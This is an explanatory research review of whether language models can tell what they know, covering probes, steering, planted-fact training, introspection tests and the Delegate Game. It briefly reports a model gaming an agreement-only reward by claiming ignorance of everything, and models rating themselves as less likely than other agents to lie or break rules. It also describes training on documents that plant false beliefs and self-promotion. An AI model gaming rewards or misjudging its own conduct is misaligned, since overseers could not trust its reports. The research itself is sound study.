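A high probe score doesn't prove self-knowledge, because the hidden state also reflects the text of the question, and the probe may be detecting an odd name or telltale wording. Galeone and colleagues' perfect score came from names they describe as clearly non-existent, which makes Norlandia a weak test. They reply that one attention head also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly. That strengthens their case, but obscure names can look unusual too.

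The same problem affects one of the most striking gaps between what a probe can detect and what a model does. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe can separate the answerable from the unanswerable questions in Yin and colleagues' collection with 97.4 per cent accuracy, yet the model declined only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones. It declined about 27 per cent of the answerable ones, so its refusals didn't distinguish the two kinds. But near-perfect separation on this collection turned out to be mostly specific to the test set. The probe may have detected a philosophical or speculative style of question, in which case the gap is much smaller than the two figures suggest.

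One remedy is to test how well a classifier does without the hidden state. For the Polish names, a classifier given only their letters reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes. By the usual conversion, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.1 for spelling alone and 1.5 to 2.1 for the hidden states. The probes detect something more than spelling, but spelling could still account for a good part of their success.

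Kazei applied the same control to the correctness of answers, using classifiers given the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3 1.7B, the probe predicted whether answers were right only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, which is within the noise. Its advantage was larger in predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer, at 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular things, the probe's advantage in predicting correctness was 4.4 points for Qwen but 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Some models' hidden states therefore contain a good deal of information about whether an answer will be right beyond what the question reveals, while a simple probe finds little in others. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored only slightly better than the smaller one, so size doesn't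 explain the difference.

Another remedy is to make the questions identical except for the name. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, paired questions such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", where the second novel is fictional. They subtracted the average hidden state for the real things from the average for the fictional ones, which cancels much of what the questions have in common:

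d = (average x for fictional names) − (average x for real names).

A pattern derived from only 64 pairs raised or lowered abstention in Qwen3 4B on 128 new pairs. It worked best in the middle layers and outperformed a pattern derived from two unrelated sets of questions. The pairs remove differences in wording, but the names still differ, so this design can't fully answer the objection about style.

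Itai and colleagues also derived patterns from ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Steering with any of the three patterns also affected the other kinds of abstention, which suggests that the patterns share a component. Part of what the researchers added was probably a general reluctance to reply. Successful steering shows that a model can abstain, but it is weaker evidence that unfamiliar names cause its ordinary abstentions. Better evidence comes from Ferrando and colleagues' removal of the unknown-name pattern and from the success of labels based on what the model could recall.

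### Recalling something isn't recalling the truth

The most serious objection grants that the signal is real and disputes what it is a signal of. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states show whether a model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, which may be false or irrelevant. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a strong association between the man and the city. A model that says an obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has nothing to use. (The researchers' example of a correct association has Obama studying in Chicago, where in fact he taught.)

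To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Methods for detecting hallucinations worked well on the unassociated errors, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. On the associated errors they scored between 0.48 and 0.69, and the low end of that range is no better than chance. Similarly, when the model was trained both to refuse and to keep its correct answers, it learned to refuse 82 per cent of the questions that led to unassociated errors but only 33 per cent of those that led to associated ones.

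Associated errors and correct answers are similar partly because Cheang and colleagues defined both groups as relying on the subject's name. They acknowledge this for the attention results, and report that other interventions on the hidden states produced the same pattern. The difference in how well refusal training worked is also a practical result that the definitions don't guarantee.

Associated errors made up about one in a hundred errors on roughly the least popular third of subjects, but nearly three in ten on the most popular. The Karpathy example, in which Claude recognised a name and produced a plausible fact from the same field, fits this pattern. Tests with fabricated names therefore test for the kind of error that models can detect most easily, and passing them is little evidence that a model can tell when a vivid association is wrong.

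Nobody has taught a model anything about the Marathon crater, but the word "Marathon" is strongly associated with Greece and more weakly with Mars. An answer that places the crater in Greece may draw on the name in much the same way as a true answer would. If the crater had a meaningless name, the location would have to come from something other than the name.

A name with no associations doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that models often gave definite answers to some questions about invented subjects. For example, when asked for the constellation of a made-up star called Bolo-03459, a model answered Scorpius. The paper's explanation is that, for some types of fact, roughly the same simple calculation turns the hidden state for any subject into the answer. This calculation will produce a constellation for a star that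 doesn't exist, so the model has a candidate answer even when it recalls nothing.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used models small enough to run on a single computer, and it is uncertain how far the results extend. Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the gains from their classifier in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applied probes to Llama 3.3 70B, but used them to check names and other details in the model's own long answers, not unfamiliar names in a user's question. Of the models discussed here whose mechanism researchers have traced, only Claude 3.5 Haiku is commercial, and Anthropic has since released several generations of stronger models.

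Steering also seems to be less effective in larger models. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B version. Galeone and colleagues found the same near-perpendicular patterns in both, but their intervention had less effect on the larger model. Larger models may spread recognition over more features, or check a name in several ways, so that changing one pattern matters less. The near-total refusal that one feature caused in Gemma 2 2B is therefore a poor guide to how much a single signal controls in the assistants people now use.

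## Planting new facts to see whether the model's reports follow

Steering changes a model's internal signals and leaves its knowledge alone. Researchers can also teach a model new facts and check whether its reports about what it knows change to match. With craters, the experiment would have five steps:

1. Invent 100 craters, building all the names by the same method, and give each a location, a diameter and an age.
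2. Ask the model whether it knows the diameter of each crater.
3. Choose 50 of the craters at random and train the model on documents about them, such as encyclopedia entries and news stories. Leave out anything that shows how an assistant should reply.
4. Check which diameters the model can now give correctly.
5. Ask again whether it knows each of the 100 diameters, in separate conversations.

Because chance decides which craters the model learns about, an odd spelling or a suspicious-sounding question should affect both groups about equally. So should any general change in how readily the model says "yes", which the researcher can remove by subtraction:

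effect = (rise in "yes" for taught craters) − (rise in "yes" for untaught craters).

If "yes" answers rise from 10 to 70 per cent for taught craters and from 10 to 30 per cent for untaught ones, the effect is 60 − 20 = 40 points. The subtraction is needed because new facts can make a model answer "yes" more often in general, as a single new fact did with Qwen3-32B.

The strong form of the trained-response reading predicts an effect near zero, because training on the documents doesn't favor one kind of reply over another. A clearly positive effect would mean the model's reports depend on something it learned about those particular craters.

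### A known diameter or a familiar name

A defender of the trained-response reading can accept a positive effect and explain it differently. The documents also made the names familiar, and earlier tuning may have taught the assistant to say "yes" to familiar names. A defender who argues this can no longer say the report is only a trained response, because they have accepted that it carries information about an internal state, though that state would be familiarity with the name rather than recall of the diameter.

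To test this explanation, researchers could teach the model the names of a third group of craters, using just as many documents but never giving a diameter. One document might say that geologists had measured the Marathon crater, without giving the result. The table shows how a model would answer "Do you know its diameter?" in each case.

| What the documents contain | If reports follow familiarity | If reports follow recall |
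|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the crater | No | No |
| The name, but no diameter | Yes | No |
| The name and the diameter | Yes | Yes |

Researchers could also teach a model only the diameter of some craters and only the age of others. All the names would then be equally familiar, so a model that correctly reported which fact it had learned would be responding to more than the name.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity matters. *HalluHard* (2026) used the same question templates for fabricated things and very obscure real ones, and models had more trouble with the real ones. The proposed explanation is that obscure names leave traces in the training text, which make a model more likely to guess, while fabricated names usually leave none. But a guess about a real thing also has some chance of being right, which could encourage guessing. Teaching a model names without any facts about them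 would separate the two explanations, because the researchers would control the traces and no guess could be right.

Planted facts affect a model's confidence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on invented biographies and found that they made up details about people who weren't in the biographies, but with less confidence than they showed about people who were. Confidence here means the probabilities the models gave to words, so the result doesn't settle whether the models would answer "Do you know?" differently for the two groups.

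### Reports about fictional events

To test such reports directly, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small assistant, on half of the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a collection about events that never happened. They then used ordinary trivia to train it to report its knowledge better, and tested it on the fictional events again.

Their training method is called ESMA, short for Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment. It works by trial and error:

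1. Make 32 copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights.
2. Ask each copy 256 trivia questions, and separately ask whether it knows the answers.
3. Score each copy on both sets of replies.
4. Change the original model's weights in the directions that produced high scores and away from those that produced low ones.
5. Repeat this 750 times.

If εᵢ is the random change in copy i and Fᵢ is how far that copy's score was above or below the average, the update is

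new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) Σ Fᵢεᵢ,

where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. The scores come from this table:

| Direct answer | "Do you know the answer?" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 2 |
| Correct | No | 1 |
| Wrong | No | 1 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 |

Suppose a direct answer has a chance p of being right. Saying "yes" earns 2p points on average, while saying "no" earns 1 point whether the answer is right or wrong, so the reward favours "yes" when p is above one half. This reward also removes an incentive to game it. When Park and colleagues rewarded only agreement between the two replies, the model at first learned to answer "I don't know" to every direct question, which made its claims of ignorance true.

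The next table shows the results on the fictional events. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming they all describe the same questions.

| Stage | Correct answers | Raw agreement | d′ | Said it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 76.18% | 0.23 | about 23% |
| After learning the facts | 51.64% | 53.92% | 0.20 | over 45% |
| After ESMA as well | 51.09% | 48.97% | 0.65 | under 0.1% |

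The middle row comes closest to the crater experiment, because the model had learned new facts but had no new training in how to report them. It said "yes" about twice as often as before, or more, yet its "yes" answers hardly distinguished what it could answer from what it couldn't. The trained-response reading predicts this result. We would also expect it from a model with little self-knowledge of any kind, and this one had a d′ of only 0.20 on ordinary trivia. Qwen2.5 14B, which scored 0.90 on trivia before any ESMA training, would have been a fairer test.

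Park and colleagues take the rise in d′ to 0.65 as evidence that ESMA linked the model's reports to its newly acquired knowledge. The agreement figure gives reason to doubt this. The model scored 48.97 per cent, and it would have scored 48.91 per cent by saying "no" to every question, because that is the share it got wrong. It could answer about half the questions but almost always said it did not know the answer. The d′ of 0.65 therefore depends on a few "yes" replies, and the model's threshold for saying "yes" was extremely high, with a criterion above 3.

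Familiarity with the questions is also a problem. The researchers chose fictional events so that the model couldn't have seen them in pretraining, but then they trained it on the questions themselves. An accuracy of about half suggests that the test included both taught and untaught pairs. If so, the model had been trained on the exact wording of most of the questions it could answer, and it could have said "yes" to a few of those because it recognised the wording.

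### A trained skill, or one that was already there

ESMA did teach the model something that carried over to other tests. Training on English trivia alone raised the same model's d′ from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, another set of factual questions, and from 0.49 to 0.63 on questions in Spanish. But a good general sense of which questions are hard would also carry over. Fictional facts are valuable because chance, not difficulty, can decide which ones a model learns, but the evidence from them is weak.

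Some of the ability was there before ESMA. Park and colleagues found that the probabilities the original model gave to "Yes" and "No" separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67. By the usual conversion, that is a d′ of about 0.63, three times the d′ of its actual "Yes" and "No" answers. The base version of the model had a d′ of 0.44, also higher than the assistant's. ESMA raised the AUROC to 0.75, so it probably improved the signal as well as the model's use of it.

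Training a model to abstain doesn't necessarily have this effect. The researchers trained the base version with R-Tuning, which adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to answers. The resulting model did very well on R-Tuning's own measure, but its d′ on the "Do you know?" question fell from 0.44 to −0.24.

Later training can also erase the planted facts. The researchers tried two standard reinforcement learning methods in place of ESMA, and the model forgot nearly all the fictional events before its reports had measurably improved. Anyone running a planted-fact experiment therefore has to test recall again at the end.

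### Recalling everything and then stopping

A model may also need to know how much it knows. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained models on the diaries of between 1,000 and 64,000 invented people. Each person wrote one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The researchers then asked for all of one person's entries in order. To pass, a model had to reproduce every entry exactly, without making up any more.

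The models' training for this task included the request and the correct reply for 90 per cent of the diarists. The test used diarists whose entries were in the training data but whose full diaries the models had never been trained to recite. Success therefore shows that the models can apply a trained skill to facts that were not used to train it.

Small models tended to recall a random number of entries, while larger ones were more likely to recall the right number. With 32,000 diarists, a 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT passed 92 per cent of the time. The smallest Pythia model managed 22 per cent and the smallest model from Google's Flan-T5 family 13 per cent. Longer diaries were no harder than short ones. All the models did better when each person's entries formed a single document, which suggests that the main difficulty was gathering separate memories and knowing when there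 were no more.

Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know about these people. A model wouldn't need to know the total in advance, because it could recall one entry, look for the next, and stop when it found nothing. When the researchers started a reply with the second entry, the OPT and Pythia models continued with the third, which fits this explanation. Stopping because a search has failed would still be the modest kind of self-knowledge that matters for the crater question.

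Here too, a model might use its familiarity with a name to estimate the number of entries, since someone with eight entries appears in eight documents. Researchers could check this by repeating some people's entries more often during training. Every diarist also had at least one entry, so the test has no equivalent of the Marathon crater. A model that has only practised reciting diaries might well invent a diary for someone who never kept one.

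### Other invented things start to seem real

Planting facts can change a model's answers about things the new documents never mention. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents that treated one false statement as true. The researchers then asked the copies, in the "real or fictional" format, about invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, and about real things of the same types.

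| Average over the items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that real things are real | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Probability that invented things are real | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Separation | 0.938 | 0.620 |

The copies still accepted real things but were now much more likely to accept invented ones. If we treat the averages as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ falls from about 4.0 to 2.2 and the criterion moves from 0.40 to −0.69. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the models became worse at telling the two apart and more biased toward answering "real".

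*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* calls this reality drift and found more of it. The documents in its main experiments described habits that the researchers wanted a model to acquire, such as promoting itself, and mentioned invented organisations in passing. The table gives the separation between real and made-up things, in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant.

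| Model | Before | Assistant trained on the documents | Change learned by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |

The training affected famous fiction as well. Qwen gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3 per cent chance of being real before training on the documents and 53 per cent afterwards. A probe of Qwen's internal states also separated real from made-up things much less well after the training, so the training changed more than the model's choice of words.

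Teaching a finished assistant about one made-up crater should therefore also make it more likely to treat untaught craters as real. A researcher who doesn't test untaught craters for comparison could mistake this general shift for new self-knowledge.

The drift nearly disappears when the documents come before instruction tuning. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen3 14B on the documents and then tuned it as an assistant. They gave a control model the same tuning after training it on ordinary web text instead. The control gave the things named in the documents a 53 per cent chance of being real, while the model trained on the documents gave them about 95 per cent. For other made-up things, the two models differed by only 5 points. Subtracting this from the 42-point difference for the things named in the documents leaves an effect of about 37 points.

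The trained-response reading predicts that a model will treat both groups alike until tuning rewards a difference. This result counts against that prediction, because the two models had the same tuning and differed in what they had read. But the question was whether something is real, not whether the model knows anything about it. The documents also made the names familiar, and nobody assigned the names to the two groups at random.

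### The experiment that is still missing

In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) controlled more closely what a model had learned. Suslov trained Qwen3-0.6B on questions and answers about invented people until it correctly answered every question in a sample of 384 training questions, and left other invented people out of the training. An added classifier then used the model's internal state at the end of each question to predict whether the model had been trained on the facts needed to answer it.

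The classifier was right 67 to 69 per cent of the time. It did worst on questions that mixed seen and unseen facts, getting only about half of them right. The model's state therefore contained some information about what it had learned. But a classifier trained on labelled examples made the judgement, so the result doesn't show that the model's own "yes" or "no" would reflect that information. The classifier could also have relied on the names of the people the model had studied.

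Nobody appears to have published the decisive version of the experiment. Researchers would randomly assign matched names to three groups: no documents, documents with the name alone, and documents with the name and the facts. They would train the base model on the documents, then apply the same instruction tuning, with no examples about any of the names. Finally, they would compare what the assistant can recall with its answers to "Do you know its diameter?" and with its replies to an ordinary request to describe the crater.

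The main obstacle is cost, because the tuning has to come after training on the documents. A reasonable first attempt would be to train a base model on the documents and add the resulting weight changes to a finished assistant, which is much cheaper and avoids most of the drift.

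## Whether recognising one's own ignorance is introspection

Suppose a model correctly says that it knows the diameter of Chicxulub but not that of Maple Creek. Someone who had never used the model could have guessed the same, because Chicxulub is famous and Maple Creek isn't. Introspection requires information that the outsider lacks, so researchers test for it by comparing the model's answers about itself with an observer's guesses.

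### The model against an observer

Philosophers call a person's special access to their own mind privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example: you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it. A test of privileged access to knowledge has four steps:

1. Ask a model many questions and record which ones it answers correctly.
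2. In separate conversations, ask the model to predict whether it will answer each question correctly.
3. Give an observer the same public information and ask for the same predictions. The observer might be a second model that rates how hard each question is.
4. Subtract one score from the other:

advantage = (accuracy of the model's predictions about itself) − (accuracy of the observer's predictions about the model).

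If the model predicts 800 of 1,000 results correctly and the observer predicts 790, the model's reports add almost nothing to what anyone could work out from the questions. If the observer predicts only 600, the model probably has information that the observer lacks. The most revealing questions are about subjects that the model remembers better or worse than their fame would suggest, for example if it has retained the diameter of Maple Creek but not that of a better-known crater.

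The Marathon crater is no use for this test. No model can recall its diameter, so an observer who knows that the crater is made up will predict every failure, and the model can't predict its own failures any better.

Comșa and Shanahan argue that introspection doesn't require privileged access. Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that the mind is directly present to itself. They think people may work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's, by applying a general understanding of minds to their own behaviour. If so, the test could set a standard that human introspection doesn't meet. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a mental state causes an accurate report of that state. They would count it as introspection if a model answered a question several times out of the user's sight, measured how similar the answers were, and reported being unsure when the answers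 differed.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The fever causes the correct answer, but hardly anyone would call reading a thermometer introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a process is introspective only if it reveals an AI's internal states more reliably than any process that an outsider without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Comparing several hidden answers would not qualify, because an outsider can also ask the question several times and compare the answers. The stricter rule also has a practical basis, since asking the model about itself has no advantage over asking an outsider who can do as well.

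Song and colleagues also tested Comșa and Shanahan's main example, in which a model estimates its own sampling temperature. Four models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judged whether the setting was high or low. They nearly always labelled the setting "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever it really was. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance.

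These results weaken the example more than they weaken the definition, which already requires reports to be accurate. Temperature is also a poor stand-in for knowledge. The program applies it to the scores for the next word after the network has calculated them, so the network can detect it only from the text written so far. Whether a fact is available, however, can affect the network's calculations before the reply begins.

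### Models that predict one another

Binder, Chua and colleagues compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with other models' predictions of it in *Looking Inward* (2024). A typical question was what the second character of a model's reply would be if it had to complete a certain sentence. They trained each model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new tasks.

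Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour helped little after the first 10,000. The researchers suggest that a model may begin to work out its reply internally and then read off the property it was asked to predict. If the same process works for knowledge, a model could produce a candidate answer internally and use that answer's probability to judge whether it knows.

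The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models couldn't predict features of their longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers, and GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate at predicting the same for Llama. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how they would respond to altered prompts, and found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

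Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for the positive results. A model might predict itself better than a dissimilar model could simply because it is most similar to itself, without any special access. To account for this, they compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which training began. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and checked whether its answers matched the probabilities it gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from the similarity between models. The correlations were also weak, never above 0.25.

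This control may be too strict. A person asked whether their identical twin knows the date of a battle might answer by checking their own memory, since both had the same schooling. That memory isn't public information about the other twin. A near-copy of a model could likewise use its own internal state to predict the model. Even if it does this as well as the model predicts itself, the model may still have information that an ordinary observer lacks. The grammar study also used models with no special training in predicting themselves, unlike Binder and colleagues' models, so the two results don't directly conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

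### The same test for factual knowledge

Testing a model on behaviour or grammar is quite different from testing whether it knows a fact. Binder and colleagues point out that Kadavath and colleagues had already run a version of the test on knowledge, which found the small differences between two base models reported earlier. Binder and colleagues describe those results as mixed but generally positive.

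Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested factual knowledge more thoroughly in *Masked by Consensus* (2026). They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its hidden state at the end of the question, and other probes to predict the same thing from a different model's hidden state. If a model has private information about its own success, the probes that read that model's hidden state should do better.

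Over all the questions, the probes did about equally well. However, the models succeeded or failed together on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so a probe could use one model's state to predict whether another would succeed. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the probes that read a model's own state did better in all nine pairings of a model with a set of factual questions. They had no advantage in mathematics, where difficulty may depend more on the problem than on what a model remembers.

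Choosing these questions puts the observer at a disadvantage, because a hidden state that reflects the observer's own memory now points to the wrong answer. But this can happen only if hidden states reflect what each model remembers, so the result is still evidence of private information. The signal is weak, though. When the researchers included a larger model, the average advantage on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. Their figures imply that even probes that read a model's own state scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, where 0.5 is chance.

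Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment that tested whether models can report on their own use of knowledge. The prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model then rated, on a three-level scale, how strongly its internal processing favoured the true answer or the false one. Llama 3 70B judged the strength of the true answer correctly 46 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that received only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time. The classifier had an advantage, because it could learn from up to 450 examples while the model had 30, but its success shows that the task doesn't require access to the model's later processing.

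### Monkeys that decline a memory test

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals. Animals can't say "I don't know", but *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes a method that lets them decline a memory test instead. A correct answer earns a large reward, while declining earns a small but guaranteed one. An animal that can tell whether it remembers should decline the tests it is likely to fail, and monkeys often do.

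Monkeys might decline difficult tests without monitoring their memory. If a monkey keeps failing when certain pictures appear, it can learn to avoid those pictures, and an observer who saw the pictures and the results could learn the same rule. This explanation is hard to rule out when the monkey can see the test before declining it. Being torn between the pictures could also be enough to make the monkey decline.

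In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton tried to separate the two explanations by offering the choice earlier. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then, before the test pictures appeared, chose whether to take the test. The test was to pick out the picture it had seen. On other trials the monkey had to take the test.

According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox that reviews this work, the monkeys' accuracy fell as the wait grew longer, and they declined tests after long waits. But when they were free to decline, they stayed accurate on the tests they took after long waits. A learned rule of declining after long waits would explain the refusals but not the accuracy, because it doesn't separate the pictures a monkey remembers from those it has forgotten after equally long waits. Some pictures may be easier to remember than others, so the picture itself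 could still be a cue, as fame is for a crater.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, adds that monkeys also tend to decline the test when the experimenters haven't shown them a picture to remember. This is the closest equivalent to the Marathon crater, and it has the same weakness, because an observer who saw that there was no picture could predict that the monkey would fail.

Even if a monkey's choice depends on its memory, the monkey may not be thinking about its memory. A faint memory might just make the test less attractive than the certain reward. Singh and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Carruthers as a defender of this kind of explanation, and see the debate about animals as a precedent for the one about language models. They say that progress in the animal debate eventually required evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour.

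### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal experiments for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model decides whether to answer a question or hand it to a teammate:

1. The model answers every question in a set alone, which provides a baseline.
2. A new prompt shows it 50 other questions and which ones the teammate got right, so that it can judge the teammate's ability.
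3. For each further question, the model answers or delegates, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible for the team.
4. Ackerman checks whether it tended to delegate the questions it had got wrong alone.

The model doesn't have to describe itself in the game, so trained phrases about uncertainty are of little use. This seems to make the game a better test than asking directly. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings depended more on outward signs of difficulty, and usually less on their own uncertainty, than their choices in the game did.

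Ackerman couldn't hide the test as Hampton did, because a model needs to see the question to search its memory for the answer. The analysis therefore has to remove the effect of how hard a question looks. Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after allowing for others. With one control, the formula is

r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)],

where r₁₂ is the correlation between getting a question right alone and choosing to answer it in the game, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the correlations of each of these with how easy the question looks. Suppose r₁₂ is 0.30 and the other two are both 0.50. Then r is (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.07, so most of the apparent self-knowledge came from judging the question by its appearance.

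Ackerman's controls included the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question and its share of non-letter characters. One set of questions also had human ratings of difficulty. For models whose probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many of the 17 model versions were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the effects were modest. The largest partial correlation in any question set was 0.3, which accounts for 9 per cent of the variation that the controls leave unexplained. Where probabilities were available, Ackerman also compared a model's choices with its uncertainty when it had answered alone. That correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models can therefore act on their uncertainty to some extent, although it is only a rough guide to whether they are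 wrong.

The four question sets covered factual and scientific questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer formats. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, lists five models that showed a significant effect in all four sets: Grok 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model. A simpler measure is whether a model was more accurate on the questions it kept than on the whole set. By that measure, 8 of 11 models succeeded on multiple-choice science questions, but only 2 did on short-answer factual questions, which are the most similar to asking for a crater's diameter.

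The interim report attributes much of this difference to how willing models were to delegate. GPT-4o delegated too few of the factual questions and Grok 3 too many. Some models also changed correct answers to wrong ones during the game. A measure that allowed for these problems showed much smaller differences between the question sets. Delegating, like answering "I don't know", depends on both sensitivity and the response criterion, which are hard to separate.

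Models also relied on misleading signs. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its self-knowledge well enough for the team to beat the better of its two members, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

Another objection, drawn from animal research, is that a model might delegate just because no answer is strong enough to be chosen over delegating, since the ordinary game offers both options at once. Ackerman therefore had some of the successful models first choose whether to answer or delegate, and answer only when the question appeared again. They generally still showed the effect, though it was smaller.

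Ackerman acknowledges that the controls can't cover every outward sign. A better control would be whether other models got the same question right, since Ashuach and colleagues found that models often fail on the same questions. Ackerman tested many models on the same questions, so most of the data for this control should already exist. The newest models in the paper date from August 2025, and later ones may do better, since newer models generally did better in the game.

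### Self-descriptions that would fit any model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour are specific to them. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. For each, they measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, then asked it to predict those rates for itself and for "capable AI agents in general". The study's 12 entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

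The table shows how well each source of predictions matched a model's measured behaviour. The last column covers Capability, the only one of the nine evaluations that comes close to testing knowledge. In this evaluation, some subjects were harder for models than others.

| Source of the predictions | Correlation, all nine evaluations | Correlation, Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
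| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model on itself, with the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better overall than asking it about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because averaging several models' answers reduces noise. The one consistent effect of naming the model was that it gave lower predictions of harmful behaviour for itself than for a generic agent. The larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

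These results say little about whether a model can recognise a gap in its memory. Most of the evaluations measure conduct, and a model could be wrong about how often it gives in to pressure but right about which craters it knows. Even on Capability there was hardly anything specific to each model to discover. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is its own as

share = 1 − (r/c)²,

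where r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach with such noisy measurements. On Capability the share was about 0.04, which corresponds to an r of about 98 per cent of the maximum. Models agree on which subjects are hard, so a generic answer is nearly as good as a personal one. They may differ more over individual facts, and those are what a user asks about.

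### A separate circuit for judging what one knows

According to Lindsey, a model could have private information about its knowledge and use it without introspecting on its own activations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the mechanism that lets the model answer when a name is familiar appears to operate separately from the ones that retrieve facts about the name. Lindsey concludes that a model can use a dedicated circuit, rather than introspection, to judge what it knows.

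Similarly, a librarian can tell you whether the library owns a book by checking the catalogue, without going to the shelf. The catalogue is usually right, but it will still list a book that somebody has stolen. Claude made the same kind of mistake when it named a paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write, because it recognised his name but couldn't recall any of his papers.

Lindsey also requires a model to represent its own state before reporting it. If a researcher activates the pattern for "love" in a model and asks what it is thinking about, the model might begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" simply because the pattern makes that word likely. Lindsey wouldn't call this introspective awareness, because the model didn't recognise the thought before producing the word. An unfamiliar name could produce "I don't know" in much the same way.

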